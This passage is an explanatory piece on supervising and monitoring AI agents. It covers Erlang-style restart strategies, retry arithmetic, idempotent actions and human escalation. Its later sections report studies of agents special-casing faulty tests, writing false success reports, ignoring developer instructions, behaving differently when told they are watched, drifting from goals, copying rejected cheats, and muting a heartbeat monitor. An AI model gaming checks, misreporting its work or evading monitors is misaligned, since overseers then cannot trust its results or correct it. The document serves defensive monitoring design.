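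A separate supervisor process handles recovery because a fault can affect anything inside the failing process, including its error handling. Reactive Design Patterns' *Let-it-crash* gives the example of data corrupted by a rare programming error. The supervisor is separate from the fault and can replace the whole process.

A supervisor starts its child processes in a fixed order and monitors them. According to Erlang/OTP's *supervisor behaviour (stdlib v8.0.4)*, the programmer chooses what happens when one of them fails. The three main strategies would suit different groups of agents:

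- With one_for_one, the default, the supervisor restarts only the failed process. This suits agents that work on separate tasks.
- With rest_for_one, it restarts the failed process and all those that started after it. If a research agent, a writing agent and a reviewing agent start in that order and the writer fails, the writer and reviewer start again but the researcher keeps its work.
- With one_for_all, it restarts every process in the group. This suits agents that depend on each other's decisions, such as two agents that have agreed on an interface and are each writing one side of it.

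The programmer also chooses which exits lead to a restart. The supervisor always restarts a permanent process, never restarts a temporary one, and restarts a transient one only after an abnormal exit. An agent with a single task should be transient, since a permanent one would start the task again after finishing it. The harness should report a failed completion check as an abnormal exit, or the supervisor will treat a false success as a normal exit and won't restart the agent.

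The supervisor stops a worker by signaling it to shut down and, by default, waiting up to five seconds before killing it. An agent in the middle of a payment call may need longer.

### The restart limit and escalation

A process that fails for the same reason every time would restart forever, so each supervisor limits the number of restarts within a set period. The current default is one restart in five seconds. If restarts exceed the limit, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself. According to *Supervisor Behaviour*, the accompanying Erlang/OTP design guide, the supervisor one level up then either restarts the stopped supervisor or stops as well. If the failure continues, it can reach the top of the tree and end the whole application.

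The default limit is almost useless for agents. It would stop a harness that crashes on startup, but not an agent that works for 20 minutes before each failure, which could restart 72 times a day. A limit on restarts per task, combined with a limit on total cost, works better.

Restart and retry limits multiply when they are set at several levels. In the design guide's example, two levels each allow 10 restarts, so a crashing process below them restarts 100 times. Agent systems often have similar layers. If the software that calls the model makes up to three attempts at each request, the harness up to three at each step, and the supervisor up to three at each task, a request that always fails can be sent 27 times.

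### When a restart helps

Restarts work best on transient faults, which depend on conditions that are unlikely to recur, such as a brief network failure or an unusual sequence of events. They don't help if the same program meets the same problem again. Similarly, Armstrong (2003) points out in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* that a backup copy protects against hardware faults but not software faults, because the copied software has the same fault.

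Because an agent samples its actions, a second attempt may succeed even if nothing outside has changed. How much this helps depends on whether its failures are independent. Suppose 40% of first attempts fail, and the harness detects every failure and tries again. If attempts are independent, the share of tasks that fail four times is

0.4⁴ = 0.0256, or 2.6%

Now suppose 10% of tasks always fail, for example because the agent lacks a necessary permission. For the first-attempt failure rate to remain 40%, the other 90% of tasks must each fail with probability q, where

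0.10 + 0.90·q = 0.40

so q is 1/3. After four attempts, the share still failing is

0.10 + 0.90·(1/3)⁴ = 0.111, or about 11%

| Attempts so far | Still failed if all attempts are independent | Still failed if 10% of tasks always fail | Chance that the next attempt succeeds in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 13.3% | 17% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 11.1% | 7% |

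If attempts are independent, the next one always has a 60% chance of success. If some tasks are impossible for the agent, the chance falls with every failure, because those tasks make up a growing share of the ones that remain. An operator can tell which case applies better by comparing the success rates of first, second and third attempts in the logs.

These figures also suggest when to stop retrying. If an attempt costs $5 and a person's work on a failed task costs $40, a fourth attempt saves an average of 0.17 × $40, or about $6.70, so it is worth making. A fifth saves only about $2.70, which is less than the attempt costs.

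The calculation assumes a perfect detector, but a restart can only help with failures that somebody notices. Suppose attempts are independent, the monitor catches 60% of failures, and it raises no false alarms. Of all first attempts, 16% then fail unnoticed, and the harness accepts their results. Another 24% fail and lead to a second attempt, which again has a 16% chance of failing unnoticed. After up to four attempts, the share of tasks with a wrong result or none is

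0.16·(1 + 0.24 + 0.24² + 0.24³) + 0.24⁴ = 0.213

or about 21%, compared with 2.6% for the perfect detector. More restarts would hardly lower this figure, while a better detector would.

### What to keep after a restart

A restart with an empty history removes the misleading material that may have caused the failure. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026), a design for organizations of agents, criticizes systems that recover by asking an agent with a contaminated context to try again. But a restart also discards useful results. The test-fixing agent may have spent an hour ruling out causes, and a new agent without those results may repeat the work.

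A summary of the old run can preserve these results, but it can also preserve the mistake. If the old agent wrongly concluded that auth.ts mishandled expired logins, a summary it wrote would repeat that error. It is safer to hand over the records themselves, such as the commands the agent ran, the tests that failed and the edits it tried. A new agent with an empty history can still inherit a half-finished rewrite of auth.ts, so the harness should first restore the files to the latest version in which the most tests passed.

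Zhu's design keeps the events of the work in a log, separate from the finished files. Replaying the log restores the state of a lost task but not deleted files, because the log records only a fingerprint of their contents. The files therefore need their own backup. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, but no large evaluation.

### Agent systems with supervisors

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an assistant that runs continuously on Erlang/OTP. Its main loop and its specialist agents, such as a planner, a researcher and a coder, are separate supervised processes, each with its own history. Most of the specialists are permanent, but one that investigates past problems is transient. The system never overwrites its records, and it rebuilds its current state by replaying them. It also regularly saves its data folder with Git.

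During a 23-day trial with one user, Springdrift handled 714 timed-out model calls and several crashes of specialist agents without manual intervention. Supervisors are designed to handle transient faults such as timeouts. This result doesn't show how many tasks the agents completed correctly, and the trial didn't include a comparison with a system without supervisors.

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to agents that operate sensors and household devices. A language model writes the program for each agent. If an agent crashes, a supervisor restarts only that agent, with its saved data. After repeated crashes, the supervisor waits longer before each restart, up to an hour, whereas Erlang's would stop restarting the agent. Waiting makes sense for an agent whose network connection or sensor is temporarily down. If an agent's code fails to compile, Wactorz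 reports the problem to the user instead of restarting the agent, because the same code would fail again.

When an agent repeatedly hits runtime errors, Wactorz sends its code and the error message back to the model for repair. In a demonstration, the user asked for an agent that counted people in front of a camera and divided the count by zero once it reached ten. The agent failed three times in four seconds, the model rewrote the code, and the count continued from ten. But the new code omitted the division the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues write, "A repair restores liveness, not intent." A monitor that checked only whether the agent was running would have counted this as a full recovery. Kasnesis and colleagues haven't measured how often such repairs succeed.

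### Supervisors outside Erlang

Erlang's supervision rules are hard to copy correctly into another language. In *Supervision Without Blocking*, Uwejan and Dogdu (2026) examined four Rust supervision libraries, including their own, and cataloged 24 classes of defect. Eight of these arose because the libraries let a supervisor handle several events at once, which keeps it responsive but allows the events to interfere. An Erlang supervisor finishes processing one failure before it handles the next message, so it never acts on a half-updated record.

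In one defect, a user stopped a process while its crash report was still queued. The supervisor recorded the crash as a deliberate stop and didn't count it toward the restart limit, so a process that kept crashing could exceed the limit. In another, a late report about an old process made the supervisor mark its healthy replacement as dead.

Uwejan and Dogdu's redesign gives every restarted process a new number so the supervisor can't confuse it with its predecessor. It also keeps each process's status in a single record with fixed rules for changing it. The supervisor stays responsive during restarts. They report 241 passing tests and fixes for all 24 classes, but no speed measurements. For two classes, they also confirmed that the tests fail without the fix.

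Erlang's runtime can kill a process at almost any moment, but tasks in the Rust system take turns, and the supervisor can't stop a task that never gives up its turn. Wactorz runs on Python's asyncio, which also makes tasks take turns. An agent's commands should therefore run as separate operating-system processes, which the supervisor can kill from outside.

The redesign also lets a process finish handling its current message before it stops. This delays the stop but can help with agents, because killing an agent halfway through a payment request leaves it unclear whether the payment went through.

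### Actions that a restart can't undo

Restarting an agent does not undo the actions it has already taken. If the refund agent fails just after sending $114.30, a new agent with an empty history may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, lists such duplicates among the failures that follow restarts. Only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed include any way to roll back.

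Replacing an agent may also leave two agents working on the same task. If the first was only slow, it can still issue its refund after the replacement has done so. The harness must therefore revoke the old agent's access before starting a new one. In Zhu's design, every agent works under a temporary permission that ends after a time-out or a missed heartbeat, and a rule set in advance determines whether a call already in progress finishes or stops.

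The simplest protection against duplicates is to make actions idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a login timeout to 30 minutes is idempotent, but adding 10 minutes to it is not. A payment becomes idempotent if every request carries an identifier and the payment service ignores requests whose identifier it has already processed. The harness should create the identifier from the task, for example "refund-4821", because if each new agent made up its own, the service would treat the second request as a new refund.

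This protection depends on the service. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a harness's own log can't replace a missing duplicate check in the service. Suppose the harness records that it is about to send the refund, sends it and gets an error. The service may have processed the refund before the connection broke, so the harness has to query the service before it tries again.

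If a task fails after some of its actions have succeeded, the harness can undo those actions. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) describes the standard method, called a saga. The developer divides the task into steps and pairs each with a compensating step that reverses its effect. If a step fails, the harness runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if an agent books a flight and then a hotel but can't get a rental car, the harness cancels the hotel and then the flight.

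A compensating action, such as cancelling a hotel booking, doesn't erase the original action. Other systems can see the booking and act on it before it is cancelled, and the hotel may charge a fee. Some actions have no compensating step.

| Action | Safe to repeat? | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the contents of a file | Yes, if nobody else has changed it | Restore the old version |
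| Book a hotel room | Only if the hotel's system recognizes duplicates | Cancel, perhaps for a fee |
| Issue a refund | Only if the payment service recognizes duplicates | Ask the customer to return the money |
| Send an e-mail | No | None, except a correction |
| Delete a record that has no backup | Yes | None |

It helps to leave irreversible actions until last. The travel agent should send the itinerary only after it has made all the bookings. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* sorts actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. An agent needs explicit permission for any action in the last group.

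The developer should also choose the compensating steps in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model that has to find the right step and its inputs after a failure may invent either one. Compensating steps need the same protection against repetition as the original actions, because the harness can crash while running them. *Agent libOS* (2026) is more cautious. It records whether an action can be reversed and what happened to it, but requires separate authorization for any reversal.

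### Handing over to a person

A person can fix problems that a restart can't, for example by granting a missing permission, deciding how to handle an ambiguous request or apologizing to a customer. Before alerting the person, the harness should pause the agent so that it can't act while they read the message. The message should state the task, the rule that raised the alarm, the evidence, what the harness has already tried, and every external action that has or may have gone through. It should end with a specific question that may take only a minute to answer, such as "Order 4821 shows no refund after a timed-out request. Should the agent wait or resend the request?" If the message were only "The agent is stuck", the person would have to investigate from the beginning.

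The user may take hours to answer, so the question has to survive a restart of the harness. Wactorz stores such questions and lists them in an inbox, where the user can also approve requests to install software. The wait also needs a deadline, because otherwise the agent could wait indefinitely, which is another silent failure.

A complete set of rules for the test-fixing agent might look like this:

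| Event | Response | If it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The test command runs for over ten minutes | Kill it and return a time-out error | Restart the test environment |
| 15 steps without progress | Name the tests that still fail and the edits that had no effect | Roll back after 10 more steps |
| Still no progress | Restore the best version of the code and the matching history | Start a new agent |
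| The first new agent also fails | Start one more | Ask a person |
| The agent reports success but a required check fails | Reject the report and name the check | Roll back, then ask a person |
| A tool returns the same error to every request | Stop the agent and wait before trying the tool again | Ask a person |
| A payment may have gone through twice | Stop all further payments | Ask a person at once |

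The last two rows skip the lighter responses because another attempt by the agent would achieve nothing or could make the damage worse. The second row relies on the agent following advice, which agents often failed to do in the trials of Wink and of warnings about tool results. The harness should therefore enforce anything important. If an agent must not repeat a refund, blocking the call is safer than telling the agent not to make it.

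## Why agents that pursue goals are harder to monitor

A watchdog can be simple because an ordinary program doesn't react to it. But an agent reads its instructions, its history and often the alarm itself before choosing its next step. Watchdogs and supervisors rely on five assumptions that hold for most programs but can fail for agents.

| Assumption | Ordinary program | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| A fault doesn't react to the detector | A memory leak continues whether or not anybody measures it | A notice or an alarm can change what the agent does next |
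| A process doesn't write its health report to suit a reader | A counter goes up when a routine finishes | The model composes the report, and training may have favored reports that score well |
| Healthy behavior is known in advance | A server follows paths that its developers tested | The agent chooses its own route, which may be new |
| Progress has one agreed meaning | A receiver has accepted valid data or it hasn't | The agent can satisfy the measure without doing the work, or do the wrong task well |
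| The monitor and the monitored process fail independently | A hardware watchdog has its own circuit and clock | A monitoring model may make the same mistakes as the agent |

### Agents react to monitoring and to alarms

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents tasks in which one visible test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. With the normal instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 22 of 60 such tasks by writing a special case for the faulty test. Ghosh then added one sentence to the instructions.

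| Added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The agent solved about as many ordinary tasks as before, but the test included only 30 of them and could have missed a small drop. The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, so the agent may have been responding to a clear rule more than to the threat of detection.

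This reaction is useful, but it makes detectors harder to test because a notice changes which failures occur. Recall measured on agents that have read the notice may not apply to agents that haven't.

Alarms can also make loops worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that all six small models tested were more likely to write a failed tool call again when the call and its error message were recorded in the history. When the models always chose their most likely output, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the history, whatever the error message was. A corrective message that quotes the failed call could therefore strengthen a loop, so it is probably safer to describe the problem without quoting the call.

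Sometimes a correction changes what the agent writes but not what it does. In an example from *Seq@K* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly refused a request but wrongly gave the user's netball team as the reason. After feedback, it reworded the refusal in each new attempt but kept the same reason. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Some developers had told the agent to mark tasks as done only with their approval, but it ignored this even after repeated objections.

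*TellOnce* (2026) proposes turning each correction into a lasting rule and, where possible, having a program check the rule whenever the agent acts. A monitor can apply the same idea to its alarms. It should keep an alarm open until the failed check passes or the progress measure improves, even if the agent apologizes or offers a new plan.

### Agents write their own health reports

Unlike a step counter, which goes up when a piece of code runs, an agent's report can vary with what the reader asks. Ghosh collected 55 cheats by three Claude models. When the harness prompted the agent for a final report with anything the user should know, the agent disclosed the special case every time. Without that prompt, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. It is therefore well worth adding the question, although an agent might disclose less if the question were less direct.

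The agent may also write the report before it has any evidence. In 5 of 40 runs in a later experiment, Sonnet's first command wrote the solution and a report that the tests had passed, before any test had run. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected the report in all five runs. A monitor that read the report before the correction would have recorded a success.

Agents commonly misreport their own work in real use. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and in 23% of them the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. The study includes only problems that a developer noticed and complained about, so the 23% is not the rate of false reports.

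### Healthy agents can look abnormal

An agent that is waiting for good reason can look like one that has hung. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents in a harness where each agent stays idle until a task or message arrives in its queue. A monitor that only timed the gaps between steps would eventually flag every idle agent. A better monitor would also read the queue to distinguish agents with nothing to do from those with a problem, such as an hour-old unread message. An empty queue may still mean that a teammate forgot to send something. The harness ends the run when all queues are empty, even though the team may not have finished the task.

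A new strategy can look abnormal too. Steinder and Franke point out that developers can check in advance how ordinary services will interact, but agents work out for themselves how to interact as they run. If the test-fixing agent stops editing auth.ts and spends 40 minutes writing a simulator of the login server, a monitor trained on earlier healthy runs might report drift, even though the simulator could be the quickest way to find the fault.

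In one of Ghosh's experiments, Sonnet had an extra command-line tool that its instructions described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet used it in 7 of 60 runs, for brute-force searches and to read the tests, and only one of those runs ended in a cheat. An operator who treated any use of the tool as suspicious would have flagged six runs that did not end in a cheat.

Judge models can flag acceptable behavior as a problem. Tang and colleagues used one model to find problems in the sessions and a second pass to check its findings, and the second pass upheld only 54% of them. One recurring error was that the first model flagged behavior that didn't match its expectations, even though the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. In a live monitor, such mistakes could interrupt good work, as the warnings did in the trial by Vasudev and colleagues.

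### Efficient work on the wrong goal

Tang and colleagues describe a misunderstanding in which a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and the agent took it to mean infinite scroll. An agent can build the wrong feature quickly, without repeating a step, and write tests for it that all pass. A step timer, a loop detector and a count of passing tests would then all show a healthy run.

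Agents misread the developer's intentions in 27% of the cases. In 44% of these, the developer's request left out something important, so the agent made a plausible guess. No log contains the missing information. Before a long run, it can help to have the agent list the conditions the result must meet and ask the developer to confirm them.

An agent can also start with the right goal and lose it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the model receives at later steps. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it with the right object. For example, an agent might still be trying to delete a test account but pick the wrong account.

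In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 in a simulated stock market. The agents had to maximize profit while messages urged them to reduce emissions. The newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from the goal, several continued the drift. In a version where the goal changed partway through, most models recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept old holdings that conflicted with it.

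These agents would have stated their goal correctly if asked, so a monitor that relied on asking them would have missed the problem. It needs to compare the goal with the agent's holdings. The result is also another reason not to give a replacement agent the full history of a failed run. However, it comes from only ten runs per condition, and the effect varied a lot between models, with GPT-5.1 consistently resisting it.

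### Meeting the measure without doing the work

In Ghosh's tasks, a monitor that counted passing tests would have recorded every cheat as a full success. On tasks with one altered test, Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 43% of runs, Opus 5.5 in 6% and Haiku 5.5 in 3%. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other shortcuts that coding agents take, such as changing the expected outputs or writing code that works only for the sample inputs.

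A stall detector that watches for repeated failures would give little warning of cheating, because agents often cheat early. Ghosh found that the median cheat came at the fourth model turn, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case before running any test. The number of consecutive failed test runs separated cheats from other runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.517.

### Accidents and training to please a grader

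The same false report can have different causes. The agent may have misread the request, lost part of its context or copied a mistake from its history, or training may have taught the model to aim for whatever a grader scores well. Clearer instructions and better information can prevent accidental errors, but a model that aims for a high score may behave well only where it expects to be checked, which makes it harder to monitor.

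The evidence for accidental error is broader, since Tang and colleagues documented vague requests, premature conclusions and lost context in thousands of real sessions. Their evidence is weaker on causes than on frequency. The labels came from a model that agreed with human experts on the cause 72% of the time, and in 27% of cases the log didn't show a cause.

The evidence on training comes mostly from controlled experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a scoring program in training or a monitor in deployment. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which a model can do without being reward-seeking. For example, it could learn a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without any idea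 of what a grader rewards.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents in which the grader and the developer wanted different things. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

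Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed that tool to finish the task. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports the results for an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
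|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader's influence also grew in tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed much less over training.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader. But they come from one training run of one model family, without safety training, and mostly cover short coding tasks. They don't show how many of deployed agents' false reports have this cause.

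The cheating Ghosh reported could have come from a habit of special-casing or from an attempt to please a grader. The two would look the same because the model's reasoning was hidden. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, comes closer to separating them. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, under instructions that forbade cheating. Among agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that worked in teams and were not told this, 4 of 68 did. The agents seem to have responded to what the system would accept, but they may also have read the statement about accepted code as permission to cheat.

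*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research found behavior consistent with deliberate concealment in controlled tests of frontier models. A monitor therefore shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

### When the monitor is also an agent

Judging whether code or text makes sense often takes a second model, and operators may use several so that they can check each other. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it appears, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as

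n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth 10/2.85, or about 3.5.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases, that correlation means both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

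A monitor from a different company is therefore not necessarily independent. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. These judges compared pairs of answers, so the figures may differ for judges of agent runs.

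A verifying agent can also pursue its goal too strictly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that put too much weight on accepting only answers that were beyond doubt. Such a verifier can keep sending good work back, so the team stops making progress.

Adding agents can also leave nobody responsible for the result. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight coders. Each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the test data.

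With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases on average than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. A monitor that counted finished modules could have reported that all eight were complete while the program missed many patients.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, discover the harm or try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviors cut the gap to 4 points, so they account for 84% of it.

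That figure may be too high because the model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On a second task, recommending news articles, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Group chats helped with some models but not others. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the complete result and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap. All the agents were Claude models, so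 other models may respond differently.

A problem may still spread after a reviewer catches it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in a record that other agents could read, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated as well. The record marked the code as rejected, but it also showed how to pass the faulty test. A harness should therefore keep rejected work out of other agents' view. Models also differ in how readily they copy cheats, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in Vaid's tests, even when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

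### Checks that don't depend on the agent's honesty

Runtime monitoring can work even if agents react to monitors, write their own reports and satisfy measures without doing the work, and even if judge models share their mistakes. Many of the most useful checks don't rely on the agent's honesty. For example, a query to the payment system shows whether a refund exists, whatever the agent reports, and a time limit stops a run even if the agent gives convincing reasons to continue.

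Ghosh's test system combines several such checks. The agent works in a sealed container, and a program outside it signs a record of every tool call. The operating system counts network traffic. After the container stops, the system copies the files and runs tests the agent has never seen. Each command is limited to 60 seconds, and each run is limited to 30 model turns and 15 minutes. The agent can't write to any of these signals, unlike the assistant that muted itself through its own heartbeat file.

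These checks can catch things that a judge model misses, such as two packets that the network counter recorded in one run, probably from a routine update check. But fixed rules applied to the record caught only 27 of the 55 cheats, because many special cases looked like ordinary code. A judge model caught all 55. The best arrangement is therefore to have a judge model read a record that the agent can't edit.

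Some failures get past all of these checks. Hidden tests catch a special case only if somebody has written a test for the right behavior. Limits on time and spending don't prevent early damage, since an agent can delete a database in its first minute. Limits can also cut off good work, and 117 of Ghosh's 570 baseline runs reached the turn limit. If the request didn't specify what the developer wanted, nobody can tell from even a complete record whether the agent built the right thing. If the agent builds infinite scroll within its budget and the hidden tests check only that every item appears, the run passes, and nobody finds the mistake until the developer opens the page.
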